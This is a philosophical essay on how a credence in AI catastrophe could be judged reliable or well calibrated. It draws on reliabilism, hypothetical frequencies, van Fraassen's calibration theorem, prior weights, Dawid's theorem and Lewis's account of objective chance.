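On one view of reliability, a 10 percent credence in AI catastrophe is reliable if AI causes a catastrophe in close to 10 percent of nearby possible situations. Nobody can count these situations directly, because the real world cannot be saved and replayed like a game of Freeciv. This test does not require finding elections or epidemics that resemble AI catastrophe, but it does require deciding which possible situations count.

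### Why the actual record is not enough

Dunn imagines a professor who lies to the first student who asks a question each day, tells the truth to the second, lies to the third, and so on. Jane often asks this professor questions and believes the answers. By luck she has always been an even-numbered visitor, so every answer she has received has been true. Her method is still unreliable, because she could easily have arrived one place earlier or later.

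The same point holds for credences. Suppose Jane gives each answer a credence of 95 percent. Her friend Tom has also always been an even-numbered visitor, but he gives each answer 50 percent because he knows about the professor's habit and never knows his own place in the order. On their actual visits, Jane's calibration score is 0.0025 and Tom's is 0.25, where lower is better. In nearby situations they arrive in odd and even places equally often, so only half the answers are true. Jane's score is then about 0.2 and Tom's is 0. Dunn still regards a method's actual performance as one of the best guides to its reliability, but the two can differ.

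Unrealised cases matter even more when a forecaster has hardly any record. Tang describes a weather forecaster who is calibrated over a long period, and a counterpart who would have made the same forecasts but dies after the first. A single uncertain forecast cannot be calibrated, yet the counterpart's forecast seems just as justified as the survivor's first. Tang suggests one could explain this by calling the counterpart potentially calibrated, meaning that a longer life would have produced a calibrated record.

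The cases missing from the dead forecaster's record are the weather on other days, but for a forecast of AI catastrophe they must be other ways AI could have developed.

### What varies and what stays fixed

Dunn gives two rules for choosing the situations. The first is to vary the surroundings but keep the process fixed. To judge Jane's method, we consider visits at other times, but not situations in which she asks her fellow students instead. The second is to vary accidental patterns but keep the laws of nature and other non-accidental patterns fixed. If everyone in a coffee shop is an only child, that is an accident, unless they are there for a meeting for people without siblings. The professor's habit of alternating is not an accident, but it is an accident that the even-numbered visitors are the ones who hear the truth. Dunn admits that the distinction is vague and relies on clear cases.

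The second rule can change whether a credence counts as reliable even if the record stays the same. For example, Dunn describes a process that diagnoses broken fingers from swelling alone, with a credence of 70 percent. This credence matches the overall rate of breaks because half the patients have little pain and 50 percent of them have broken fingers, while the other half have a lot of pain and 90 percent of them do. The process is perfectly reliable if this even split is a stable feature of such patients, but not if it is an accident. If 80 percent of the patients had been in a lot of pain, 82 percent of the fingers would have been broken, and a credence of 70 percent would have been too low.

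The truth-ratio also depends on how forecasts are counted. In *What is justified credence?*, Pettigrew restates Dunn's procedure so that it counts every combination of a nearby world and a time at which the process gives the credence. This is harmless for most forecasts, but a catastrophe can stop people from forecasting. Suppose 10 of 100 nearby worlds contain an AI catastrophe, and a forecaster repeats a 10 percent credence every year, for five years in each world with a catastrophe and for 20 years in each of the others. Only 50 of the 1,850 forecasts then concern a catastrophe that happens. Counting each world once gives a truth-ratio of 10 percent, but counting every forecast gives 2.7 percent, which makes the forecaster's credence look almost four times too high.

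### Hard or easy alignment

Alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Consider a forecaster who doesn't know how difficult this will be and gives a credence of 0.2 to "alignment is hard" and 0.8 to "alignment is easy". If it is hard, catastrophe follows in 46 percent of nearby situations, since careful or lucky developers may still avoid it. If it is easy, catastrophe follows in 1 percent. The forecaster's credence in AI catastrophe is therefore

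0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.10

Many things about the development of AI are accidents in Dunn's sense, such as who runs the leading company and whether an early mishap frightens governments into action. The difficulty of alignment seems different, because it probably depends on how learning systems work, which is more like a law of nature. If so, alignment is equally difficult in every nearby situation, and the truth-ratio is either 46 percent or 1 percent, depending on how difficult that is, rather than 10 percent.

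If alignment is hard, the forecaster therefore misses by 36 percentage points. The calibration score is then 0.13, slightly worse than that of Dunn's timid process for spotting blue jays. If alignment is easy, the forecaster misses by 9 points and the score is 0.008. If a gap of 9 points counted as a match, the forecaster would pass despite overstating the risk tenfold.

This problem affects every credence that reflects uncertainty about a stable fact. Someone who has not looked up the trillionth decimal digit of π might reasonably have a 10 percent credence that it is 7. But the digit is the same in every possible situation, so the truth-ratio can only be 0 or 1.

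The result would be different if the difficulty of alignment were an accident. If researchers could easily have built AI on other principles, AI that is hard to align might emerge in 20 percent of nearby situations. The truth-ratio would then be 10 percent, matching the credence exactly. Two people could thus agree on every number in the example and still disagree about whether the forecast is reliable, because only one of them thinks the difficulty of alignment could easily have been different.

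### Does the failure discredit the credence or the test?

Critics often object that reliabilism is unfair to sensible people. Beddor illustrates the objection with Gwen and Ben, who share basic beliefs, such as that the world is roughly as it appears. Gwen is right, but a demon makes appearances misleading in Ben's world and all nearby ones. Some philosophers reply that Ben's beliefs are unjustified but that he is blameless, since he cannot detect the deception. A forecaster who says 10 percent when alignment is hard might likewise be blameless but unreliable.

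The comparison is imperfect, because Gwen meets the standard and Ben misses it only through bad luck, whereas the forecaster misses it in both kinds of world. Anyone this uncertain could meet the standard only by claiming to know more than they do, so it is a poor way to judge them.

Beddor also mentions that we could use normal situations instead of nearby ones, where "normal" means normal for the person's use of their faculties. Ben's beliefs are then reliable, because normal conditions do not include demons. On one definition, conditions are normal if they help our faculties fulfil their functions. That works reasonably well for eyesight, but it is hard to see what the function of human judgement implies about the difficulty of aligning a machine.

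Tang gives an example that counts against the test. Jack makes a series of assertions, and our only evidence about them is that he knowingly says something true 60 percent of the time and something false 40 percent of the time. Unknown to us, each assertion has an objective probability of either 0 or 1. A credence of 60 percent in each one seems justified, although it matches none of those probabilities.

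The forecaster of AI catastrophe is in a similar position, except that the possible values are 1 and 46 percent instead of 0 and 100. Tang can vindicate the credences about Jack by considering all of Jack's assertions together, since 60 percent of them are true. To do the same for alignment, we would need many other technologies whose difficulty was equally uncertain, so we would again have to look for questions that resemble this one.

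Testing a forecast only by whether it matches the truth-ratio also rewards overconfidence. The forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the truth-ratio is exactly 1 percent and no chance that it is exactly 10 percent, so announcing 1 percent gives the best chance of a match.

Dunn's graded score doesn't have this fault. The expected score is

0.2 × (0.46 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.01 − 0.10)² = 0.0324

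for an announcement of 10 percent, and 0.0405 for an announcement of 1 percent. No other number does better than 10 percent. The credence is the forecaster's best estimate of a truth-ratio they don't know, so it makes more sense to give up the requirement of a match than to condemn the credence.

The score is still informative because it measures the value of what the forecaster has yet to learn. If they found out whether alignment was hard, they would move to 46 or 1 percent, and their expected Brier score would fall by the same 0.0324, from 0.09 to 0.0576. But a reliabilist who wants the 10 percent itself to match a truth-ratio must also count worlds with different stable facts, and must find some way to weight them.

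### Frequencies in imagined repetitions

The argument so far has assumed that AI causes a catastrophe in a definite share of nearby situations. Tang needs a similar assumption even to justify a 50 percent credence that a coin tossed only once will land heads. The actual frequency of heads will be 0 or 1, so he relies on the hypothetical frequency, the share of heads in many imagined tosses.

In *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism*, Hájek attacks the standard version of this idea, on which the probability of A among the Bs is p if the frequency of As would approach p in an infinite sequence of Bs. Pruss (2012), in *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments*, points out that the sequence has to be infinite because a finite one can only yield rational frequencies, and quantum physics also uses irrational probabilities. Pruss wants to defend a view of this kind, but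 he finds fourteen of Hájek's fifteen arguments strong against the standard version.

One objection is that there is no fact about what the imagined trials would yield. If nobody tosses the coin a tenth time, the question of how it would have landed may have no answer. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey compared it to asking for the mass of the tenth planet. Hájek thinks the coin question is even worse, since a definite answer would mean the toss was not a matter of chance. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether a tenth repetition of this century would include an AI catastrophe.

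Even if every imagined toss had a definite result, the frequency of heads would depend on the order of the tosses. If heads and tails alternate forever, the limiting frequency of heads is one half. But we can rearrange the same results so that two heads come before each tail, without ever running out of either, and the limit becomes two thirds. Possible situations lack the natural order that coin tosses get from happening one after another. If infinitely many situations contain an AI catastrophe and infinitely many don't, we can list them so that the frequency of catastrophe is 10 percent, 50 percent or anything else.

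The frequency could also differ from the probability. Hájek thinks a fair coin could land heads on every toss of an infinite sequence, so that the frequency is 1 while the probability is still one half. It could also land heads once and then tails once, then heads twice and tails twice, then heads four times and tails four times, and so on. The frequency of heads would then never settle, but keep swinging between about one half and two thirds. Frequentists can answer that such sequences have a probability of 0 by the law of large numbers. But this answer uses probability to decide which sequences to disregard, when the sequences were supposed to explain what probability is.

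Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, agrees that we should not take the infinite sequence literally, and argues that frequentists don't need to. The ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3 divided by its radius, so it approaches 0 as the sphere grows. That limit is a good approximation for very large spheres, even though no infinite sphere exists. In the same way, a limiting frequency can describe a finite set of trials to within a tolerance we choose. One half describes ordinary coin tosses well if the tolerance is 5 percentage points, but it may not if the tolerance is below 1 point, because research by Persi Diaconis and colleagues suggests that a coin lands on the side it started on about 51 percent of the time.

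This answers much of Hájek's case. We no longer need to know how the tenth toss would have landed, because any sequence with the right limit gives the same approximation. The order doesn't matter either, since a finite set of tosses has the same frequency however we list them. Steeger also makes no claim about what a coin would do if tossed forever, so an endless run of heads does not contradict the theory. Steeger is content that the law of large numbers shows frequentism is self-consistent.

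A coin that someone tosses once and then destroys is the hardest case for Steeger and the one most like AI catastrophe. The frequency of heads in a single toss is either 0 or 1, and one half is a terrible approximation to either. Steeger therefore allows imagined tosses in this case, but only a large finite number. It is reasonable to believe that about half of them would have landed heads. Physicists reason similarly when they infer the properties of one gas from a large collection of imaginary gases that differ only in the arrangement of their particles.

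The finite version is more plausible, but a frequency can still differ from the probability. In 1,000 independent repetitions of an event with a probability of 10 percent, the frequency would very probably be close to 10 percent, but this claim itself relies on probability.

In practice, this method is harder to apply to AI catastrophe than to Steeger's destroyed coin, because confidence about the coin can rest on its symmetry or on a record of similar tosses, and AI catastrophe has no equivalent of either. Someone who says catastrophe would happen in 10 percent of repetitions is relying on the same arguments that led them to a 10 percent credence. The imagined repetitions therefore explain what the number means but do not independently support it.

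### Rerunning the development of AI

Hájek also argues from the example of a person who repeatedly throws darts at a bullseye. The thrower improves with practice, and a run of hits might make them confident or nervous, so the frequency of hits over the whole series may differ from the probability of a hit on any one throw. A frequentist can respond by imagining many throws with the thrower's skill fixed at one moment. Imagined reruns of AI development must likewise all start from the same state of the world, because people who remembered a narrow escape would behave differently the next time. We have to choose the date of that starting state.

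Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, discusses an account by the philosopher Dorothy Edgington that suggests how to choose. To judge how likely one event would have been if another had happened, we use the probability from just before it became clear whether the other event would happen. If nobody tossed a die at noon, the probability that it would have landed above 1 is the probability shortly before noon, which is 5/6. Hájek adds that a person unsure what the probability was should average the possible values, weighted by their credence in each. For the forecaster who is unsure about alignment, that average is 10 percent.

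The choice of date can change the result greatly. The table below extends the example with invented figures. In it, either of two kinds of AI could come to dominate, and companies are then equally likely to race each other or cooperate.

| Start of the reruns (invented figures) | Catastrophes if AI is in fact hard to align | Catastrophes if AI is in fact easy to align |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of AI dominates | 10% | 10% |
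| Once one kind dominates | 46% | 1% |
| Once companies are racing | 80% | 1.8% |
| Once companies are cooperating | 12% | 0.2% |

The share from an earlier date is always an average of the shares from later dates, weighted by how many reruns lead to each. For example, if equal numbers of reruns lead to later shares of 80 and 12 percent, the earlier share is 46 percent.

The 10 percent credence passes if the reruns start early enough for the difficulty of alignment to vary between them, but fails if they start later, when that difficulty is fixed. If AI is hard to align but companies have begun to cooperate, the truth-ratio is 12 percent and the credence nearly passes. That would be luck, because the forecaster was too optimistic about alignment and too pessimistic about the companies, and the two errors almost cancelled out.

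Starting the reruns early enough for the forecaster to pass is difficult, because the forecaster's evidence has to stay the same. *What is justified credence?* counts only situations in which the forecaster has the same ground. Someone who bases a credence on the behaviour of AI systems in 2026 would not have that ground if engineers had taken a different path in the 1950s. The day of the forecast is a more natural starting point, because every rerun then begins with the evidence the forecaster actually had. By that day, however, one kind of AI may already dominate, even if nobody yet knows how hard it is to align, so the 10 percent credence is likely to fail the test.

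Once we have chosen a date, we still have to decide what may vary after it. Illnesses, chance meetings and the order of discoveries are clearly accidents, but people's choices are harder to classify. A chief executive who delays a product by a month could easily have decided otherwise, but pressure from competitors may be as stable as the professor's habit of alternating. If that pressure makes a race inevitable, cooperation is not a nearby possibility, and the truth-ratio for AI that is hard to align is 80 percent before the race begins, compared with 46 percent if the race depends on one person's decision.

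The forecast may itself affect companies' choices. The truth-ratio counts only situations in which the forecaster gives a 10 percent credence, so if publishing that number makes companies more careful, the ratio already includes the effect. An effective warning can therefore lower the ratio and make the forecast look too pessimistic.

We must also decide whether to hold fixed known events after the starting date. Hájek discusses an example of Edgington's in which a traveller misses a flight and remarks that they would otherwise be halfway to Paris. A mechanic who has heard the news on the radio replies that the plane crashed, so the traveller would be dead. The mechanic seems to be right, although a crash was very unlikely before take-off. Edgington therefore proposes that we hold fixed later facts that bear on the result, provided they are causally independent of the change we are imagining.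 Hájek objects that the plane might have crashed because it was overloaded. The traveller's weight would then have contributed to the crash, but we would still want to hold the crash fixed.

The same choice could arise for AI. Suppose a researcher stumbles on a cheap way to align AI in 2035, and no catastrophe ever happens. Someone judging a 10 percent credence from 2026 could keep this discovery in every rerun. Almost none of the reruns would then end in catastrophe, and the credence would look much too high. If they instead let the discovery vary, because it was a lucky accident, the share ending in catastrophe might be far above 10 percent.

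The mechanic's reasoning supports holding the discovery fixed, but the mechanic was explaining what would have happened to the traveller, not judging a forecast. A passenger who boarded that plane with a one in a million credence in a crash was not a bad forecaster just because the plane did crash. To judge the credence from 2026, we should let the discovery vary across nearby situations too.

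## Judging a forecast across every world the evidence allows

The forecaster who does not know whether alignment is hard fails the test of nearby situations because alignment is equally hard in all of them. We can avoid this problem by considering every world that fits the forecaster's evidence, since alignment is hard in some of those worlds and easy in others. On this view, a 10 percent credence in AI catastrophe is right if catastrophe occurs in a tenth of all the worlds that fit the evidence.

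A credence can then be right even about something that could not have been otherwise. If someone cannot yet rule out any value for the trillionth digit of π, and we count one world for each of the ten digits, the digit is 7 in one of those worlds. A 10 percent credence that it is 7 is therefore right, even though nine of the ten worlds are mathematically impossible.

However, "a tenth of the worlds" has no clear meaning until we decide how to count them. Van Fraassen's test is much weaker and doesn't require that decision, because a credence only has to fit some imaginable collection of cases.

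### Potential calibration

Van Fraassen calls credences that pass this test potentially calibrated. The test has five steps.

1. Take the forecaster's credences in a finite set of propositions about one case, such as this century.
2. Add imagined cases that the forecaster would treat alike, giving each the same credence as the original on every question.
3. Choose any logically possible pattern of outcomes for the whole collection.
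4. For each question, find the gap between the credence and the share of cases in which the answer is yes. The largest gap is the distance from calibration.
5. The credences pass if, for every distance above zero, some choice of cases and outcomes brings them within that distance.

The last step allows an approximate match because some credences, such as 1/π (about 31.83 percent), cannot equal any fraction of a finite number of cases. But 7 cases out of 22 come within about 0.01 percentage points of 1/π, and larger collections can come closer.

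Van Fraassen proved that credences pass if and only if they obey the rules of probability. To see why coherent credences pass, suppose a forecaster gives 4 percent to human extinction by AI, 6 percent to permanent loss of control without extinction, and 90 percent to neither. If we add 99 imagined centuries to this one, and 4 of the 100 end in extinction, 6 in loss of control and 90 in neither, the three credences match the frequencies exactly. The forecaster's 10 percent credence in AI catastrophe also matches, since 10 of the 100 centuries contain one.

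The same construction works for any coherent credences. We list the mutually exclusive basic outcomes and divide the cases among them in proportion to their credences, rounding where necessary. With m basic outcomes and n cases, every gap can be kept to m/n or less. For three outcomes, 3,000 cases are enough to keep every gap within 0.1 percentage points.

Incoherent credences fail because shares of cases always add up correctly. Suppose extinction and loss of control are defined so that they don't overlap, and the forecaster gives 4 percent to extinction, 6 percent to loss of control, and 14 percent to one or the other. In any collection, the share of cases with one or the other is the sum of the two shares. The gaps between the three credences and the matching shares must therefore total at least 4 percentage points, so at least one gap is 1.33 points or more, however many cases we add.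 Any credence above 0 in a contradiction also fails, because a contradiction is true in no cases.

Coherent credences of 1, 10 and 90 percent in AI catastrophe therefore all pass. The test allows any pattern of outcomes, however far-fetched, and doesn't take into account the forecaster's evidence, so someone who had just watched an AI system take over a country could pass with a credence of 1 percent.

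Van Fraassen offers the test only as a minimum requirement. He compares it to the rule against accepting a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Like the test, that rule excludes incoherent credences and little else.

### Is it irrational to fail the test?

The mathematics is sound, but it is less clear that failing the test makes credences irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) includes the objection that the test depends only on the best case. Suppose you can have £99 for certain or take a gamble that pays either £100 or nothing. Many sensible people would take the £99, even though they give up the possibility of the best result. Perhaps a person could likewise give up the possibility of perfect calibration without being irrational.

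The philosopher Michael Caie objects that some people fail the test through no fault of their own. His main example, as Mahtani explains in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, concerns a person called Annie and a sentence that amounts to "Annie's credence in this sentence is below 50 percent".

If Annie gives the sentence 30 percent, it is true. The added cases must be sentences of the same kind to which she also gives 30 percent, so they are all true as well, and the truth-ratio is 100 percent. If she gives the sentence 60 percent, it and all the others are false, and the truth-ratio is 0. She comes closest with a credence of exactly 50 percent, which is still off by 50 points. No credence she gives the sentence can match the truth-ratio, even if all her credences obey the probability rules. The theorem doesn't cover her case because it assumes that every pattern of outcomes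 is possible whatever the person's credences are.

A forecast of AI catastrophe could create a similar problem. Suppose that if a famous forecaster announced a probability of 10 percent or more, governments would restrict AI, and catastrophe would follow in 1 percent of cases. If the forecaster announced a lower number, catastrophe would follow in 30 percent of cases. No number the forecaster could announce would match the resulting rate of catastrophe. The forecaster could at least announce one number and believe another, but Annie's sentence depends on what she believes.

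Mahtani suggests repairing the argument by asking whether Annie's credences would fit some pattern of outcomes if they were not hers, so that the sentence no longer depends on them. Caie, replying beneath her post, calls this the best way to save van Fraassen's argument. But he doubts that we should care whether credences could be calibrated in the abstract, unless calibration is a goal for the person who holds them. He thinks a defender of calibration should instead tell Annie to bring her credences as close to the frequencies as she can, which would sometimes mean breaking the probability rules.

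Caie's objection weakens the argument that everyone must be coherent, but it hardly affects the test when a credence doesn't influence the outcome. The greater problem for judging forecasts of AI catastrophe is that almost everyone passes the test.

### Why the worlds need weights

A stronger test would compare the credence with the share of worlds fitting the evidence that contain a catastrophe. Our own world is only one of these, so a credence could be right even if it turned out to be far from the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with 1,000 coin tosses of which only the first lands heads. A credence of 0.1 percent in heads on the first toss matches the frequency exactly, while a much higher credence is closer to the truth but doesn't match the frequency.

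This seems the correct result for judging a forecast, because a person who could not tell the first toss from the others had no reason to give it a higher credence. Some philosophers, however, take the result as a reason to reject calibration as a goal.

The harder problem is measuring how much of the range contains a catastrophe. Suppose a world consists of ten dangerous technologies, each of which either causes a disaster or does not, so that there are 1,024 possible worlds. After nine technologies have proved safe, the evidence allows only two of these worlds, which differ in whether the tenth causes a disaster. The credence in a disaster then depends entirely on the weights those two worlds had at the start.

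| Weights before any evidence (invented example) | Credence in a disaster after nine safe technologies |
|---|---|
| Equal weight to every sequence | 50% |
| Equal weight to every number of disasters from 0 to 10, divided equally among the sequences with that number | 9.1% |
| Half the weight to the sequence with no disasters, and the rest divided equally among the others | 0.1% |

All three forecasters have the same evidence, consider the same worlds and make no mistakes. Anyone who calls one of their credences right and the others wrong has to defend a choice of weights.

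### Where the weights might come from

The principle of indifference gives equal weight to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The first row of the table applies it to sequences and gives 50 percent, while the second applies it to numbers of disasters and gives 9.1 percent. Treating every sequence equally also makes it impossible to learn from experience, since the credence in a disaster from the next technology stays at 50 percent however many have been safe.

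Equal weights may be impossible if there are infinitely many worlds. If we can list the worlds one by one, any equal weight above 0 gives an infinite total and a weight of 0 gives a total of 0, but the total should be 1. Wei Dai raises a more general difficulty in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* Weights assigned before any evidence should represent total ignorance, but any particular set of weights already contains information. Dai considers whether evolution could have supplied that information through our genes, but evolution would then have needed starting weights of its own.

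Another approach gives more weight to simpler worlds. Solomonoff induction, a well-known version, treats everything we observe as the output of a computer program and halves a program's weight for each extra binary digit it contains. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, explains why this is attractive. A law on which the sun keeps rising every day is shorter to write down than one on which it rises every day until 1 June 2026 and never again, so it gets more weight.

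But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Matolcsi points out that in some contorted language, a very short program would describe the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room. Enough evidence overwhelms such differences, but a person deciding whether to enter the room has only limited evidence. If a change of language made the programs for all catastrophic worlds ten binary digits shorter and left the others alone, the odds of catastrophe would rise 1,024-fold, and a credence of 10 percent would become 99.1 percent.

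Perhaps the evidence itself determines the weights, because it supports each hypothesis to an objective degree. Philosophers call this degree logical or evidential probability. Tang leaves it out of his theory of justified credence for two reasons. First, attempts to say exactly what logical probabilities are have met serious objections, and he does not want his theory to depend on how those are answered. Comesaña replies that many of these objections do not count against the existence of such probabilities. Second, the theory could become circular, explaining justified credence by the credence a person ought to have.

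The objection is fair, but it applies to the explanation of the standard, not to the standard itself. If there is one credence that the evidence supports, a forecaster who holds it has done well, even if nobody can define "supports" in simpler terms. The standard is hard to apply in practice because people who disagree about AI catastrophe also disagree about what the evidence supports, and there is no independent way to measure it.

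The remaining option is to use the forecaster's own priors, or starting credences. These are available in principle, but they make the test circular. Among the worlds that still fit the evidence, the share of the weight held by catastrophic ones is then the credence that the forecaster should have, given those priors. Anyone who updates correctly will pass, whether they end up at 1, 10 or 90 percent. The test can still catch mistakes, such as announcing 10 percent when one's own assumptions imply 6, but it cannot show that the assumptions were reasonable.

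Dai leans towards the view that the weights are personal. On this interpretation, all possible worlds are real, and the weight a person gives a world is how much they care about what happens in it. Arbitrary weights would then be less of a problem, since people can care about different things. One reader asked why they shouldn't care only about worlds where everything goes well. Dai answered that the reader presumably does care about other worlds and wants to improve them too. That may be true, but it gives us no way to show that someone who cares only about safe worlds, and so has a credence of 0 in AI catastrophe, has made a mistake.

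Matolcsi is also dissatisfied with treating credences as a matter of taste, since a friend who gives a 50 percent chance that Bigfoot is next door seems to be wrong about something. He considers defining probabilities by the bets a person would accept. Money is a poor stake because its value can depend on the outcome, and winnings from a bet on human extinction would be worthless. He therefore uses an imaginary stake, a happy planet that would appear far away and be unaffected by events on Earth. A person has a 10 percent credence in AI catastrophe if they are indifferent between getting the planet if a catastrophe happens and getting it if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.1. This gives the credence a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that the friend is wrong, since the friend would happily bet on Bigfoot at even odds.

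### Dawid's theorem

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid proved that coherent forecasters are certain they will be calibrated in the long run.

Dawid's forecaster announces a probability each day for an event on the following day. The forecasts all come from one coherent set of credences, which the forecaster updates on everything that has happened so far. To test them, we pick out some of the days. We can use any rule we like, provided it relies only on what the forecaster knew before the event. The theorem says that if the rule picks out infinitely many days, then, with probability 1,

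share of those events that happen − average forecast for them → 0

If the rule picks the days with forecasts very close to 10 percent, the forecaster is certain that about a tenth of those events will happen.

The reason is that the expected difference between each day's outcome and its forecast is 0 by the forecaster's own credences, whatever happened earlier, so the differences average out over enough days. The rule for picking days must not use their outcomes, because someone who picked only dry days would find that it never rained.

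This kind of calibration is demanding because we can choose which days to check. Suppose it rains every other day, and a forecaster announces (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n. (With r = 0 and n = 9, this formula gives the 9.1 percent in the table.) The forecasts settle at about 50 percent and it rains on half the days, so the forecaster looks calibrated. But if we check only the days that follow a rainy day, the forecasts are still about 50 percent and it never rains. At the outset, the forecaster was certain that such a mismatch would not happen.

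The weak point is the phrase "with probability 1", because the probability is the forecaster's own. The forecaster is badly calibrated forever in some possible worlds, and the theorem shows only that the forecaster gives those worlds a total probability of 0. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and, by the theorem, certain of being calibrated, but Kadane expects their forecasts to fail within days.

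The same goes for people who forecast AI catastrophe. Suppose three coherent people give it 1, 10 and 90 percent. Each is certain that their own forecasts will match the frequencies in the long run, but they can't all be right if they disagree in this way about many similar questions. Their certainty follows from coherence alone, so it isn't evidence that any of them is reliable. Relying on the long run is also strange here, because human extinction would end the series of forecasts.

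Dawid found the result disturbing. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that, in the forecaster's view, the next day's maximum has a 50 percent chance of exceeding, and the maximum exceeds it on 80 of the first 100 days. By the forecaster's own credences, the chance of a result at least that high was less than one in a billion. Most of us would conclude that the method is faulty and start adjusting the forecasts. But a coherent forecaster cannot correct them further, because they already take the whole record into account.

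Dawid thinks people should correct themselves anyway. He recommends that they treat their own credences like the output of a medical diagnosis program, which doctors use while it seems to work and replace when it doesn't. He accepts that this is incoherent and that nothing guarantees better results. Kadane is less troubled, partly because no finite run of bad forecasts proves anything about the infinite long run. He adds that the theorem requires people to state in advance how they would respond to every possible future discovery, which no human could do.

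Dawid's advice seems right for anyone with a track record. A forecaster whose 10 percent forecasts come true 30 percent of the time should lose confidence in them, whatever the theorem implies. The advice is harder to follow for AI catastrophe, because evidence of poor calibration would have to come from forecasts of other events.

### A million simulated civilisations

One thought experiment from recent debate about AI risk appears to need no record. An ideal reasoner simulates a million civilisations, atom by atom, as each builds superintelligence, and counts how many end in catastrophe. If 100,000 do, the right credence is 10 percent, and chance would typically shift that share by only about 0.03 percentage points.

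The thought experiment is a good argument against the claim that an unprecedented event cannot have a probability. Astronomers on a planet that no meteor has hit could still use physics to work out what a Moon-sized meteor would do. People who argue about AI catastrophe likewise rely on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and everyday evidence bears on many of them. A careful enough reasoner could learn far more from that evidence than anyone has so far.

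But the reasoner also needs a definition of catastrophe that applies to a simulation. Extinction is fairly easy to recognise, but permanent loss of control is harder because people who have lost control when the simulation stops might have regained it a year later.

Unlimited computing power does not supply missing evidence either. People disagree about which theory of advanced AI is correct, unlike the astronomers, who agree about gravity. If one theory predicts catastrophe, another predicts safety, and both have predicted everything observed so far equally well, the observations do not change their relative weights. Defenders of the thought experiment can reply that rival theories rarely make all the same predictions, and that a patient reasoner would find the differences. That is plausible for some disputes about AI, but nobody has shown it for the disputes that matter most to the risk.

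Above all, the reasoner has to choose the million civilisations. They should all look like ours so far and vary in the respects that our evidence leaves open, but deciding how often each variation should appear is the same problem as choosing weights. With the earlier figures for hard and easy alignment, catastrophe occurs in 10 percent of the civilisations if a fifth of them face hard alignment, and in 23.5 percent if half of them do. The simulation can establish how often catastrophe follows in each group, which would settle a great deal, but whoever sets it up chooses the sizes of the groups.

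The reasoner could avoid that choice by making every civilisation an exact copy of ours as it is today. If the laws of nature leave nothing to chance, all million copies will have the same outcome, and the count will be either none or a million. If the laws leave something to chance, the count could fall in between, and it would estimate the objective chance of catastrophe and no longer depend on anybody's evidence or priors.

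## Matching the objective chance of catastrophe

A tritium atom has about a 5.5 percent chance of decaying within a year. As Lewis argued in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, we take such a chance to be a fact about that one atom, regardless of what anyone believes or whether similar atoms exist. If AI catastrophe has an objective chance of this kind, a 10 percent credence succeeds if that chance is 10 percent. We can judge the credence by this standard without collecting other forecasts or counting possible worlds.

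### Chance as the aim of credence

A belief succeeds if it is true, but a credence of 10 percent cannot be true. Coherence is not enough for a credence to succeed, because it corresponds only to consistency among beliefs, and consistent beliefs can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* says that credences still need "an analogue of truth". Hájek, in an unpublished paper that Tang cites, proposes that this analogue is agreement with objective chance, so that a credence succeeds if it matches the chance of the event.

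The proposal fits the way we talk about dice. Someone with a credence of 1/6 in rolling a six is right, whatever number comes up. Likewise, a 10 percent credence in AI catastrophe could be exactly right whether or not it happens, which is impossible if we measure success by the Brier score.

Lewis's Principal Principle connects chance to what a person should believe. In symbols,

C(A | X and E) = x

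where C is any reasonable set of starting credences, A is an event, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and E is any admissible evidence. Evidence is admissible if it bears on the event only by bearing on its chance. In short, a person who knows the chance should adopt it as their credence, unless they have more direct news of the outcome.

Suppose you are certain that a coin to be tossed at noon has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. You then learn that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. That would normally be a reason to doubt that the chance is 50 percent, but Lewis says that if you remain certain of the chance, your credence in heads should stay at 50 percent. If a reliable witness tells you after noon that the coin landed heads, that evidence is inadmissible, and your credence should rise to nearly 100 percent.

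People who do not know the chance should average the possibilities. Lewis imagines someone with a credence of 27 percent that the chance of heads is 50 percent, 22 percent that it is 35 percent, and 51 percent that it is 80 percent. Their credence in heads should be

0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62

although they are certain that the chance is not 62 percent. The forecaster who reached 10 percent by averaging 46 percent (if alignment is hard) and 1 percent (if it is easy) reasoned in the same way.

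Published credences in AI catastrophe are probably averages over the chances the forecaster considers possible. If a forecaster were certain of the chance, no admissible evidence could change their credence. Carlsmith's estimate changed with his mood, so he was evidently unsure what the chance was.

### What would make the chance 10 percent?

Philosophers disagree about what a chance is, and their accounts have different consequences for AI catastrophe.

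Karl Popper thought that chances are propensities, or physical tendencies of a situation to produce certain outcomes. In the 1950s he defined them through repeatable experiments, so a fair coin toss is one that tends to land heads half the time in the long run. This definition is little help with an event that nobody can repeat. He later described propensities as properties of the whole physical situation, and other philosophers have also accepted propensities to produce a particular result on a single occasion. On this view, the present state of the world could have a 10 percent tendency to lead to an AI catastrophe.

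The propensity account of chance is the most convenient one for a single forecast, but it explains little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Gillies objects that nobody can test claims about single-case propensities, and Christopher Hitchcock objects that calling a property a propensity of a certain strength hardly explains what the property is.

Lewis later developed an account without such tendencies. We compare theories of the whole universe by their simplicity, strength (how much they cover) and fit (how probable they make the actual course of history). The chances are whatever the probabilistic laws of the best theory imply. Even an atom of a unique kind can have a 10 percent chance of decaying within a year, if a simple law that covers all atoms implies it. The laws of physics and the complete state of the world could likewise imply a chance of AI catastrophe,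 but nobody could calculate it.

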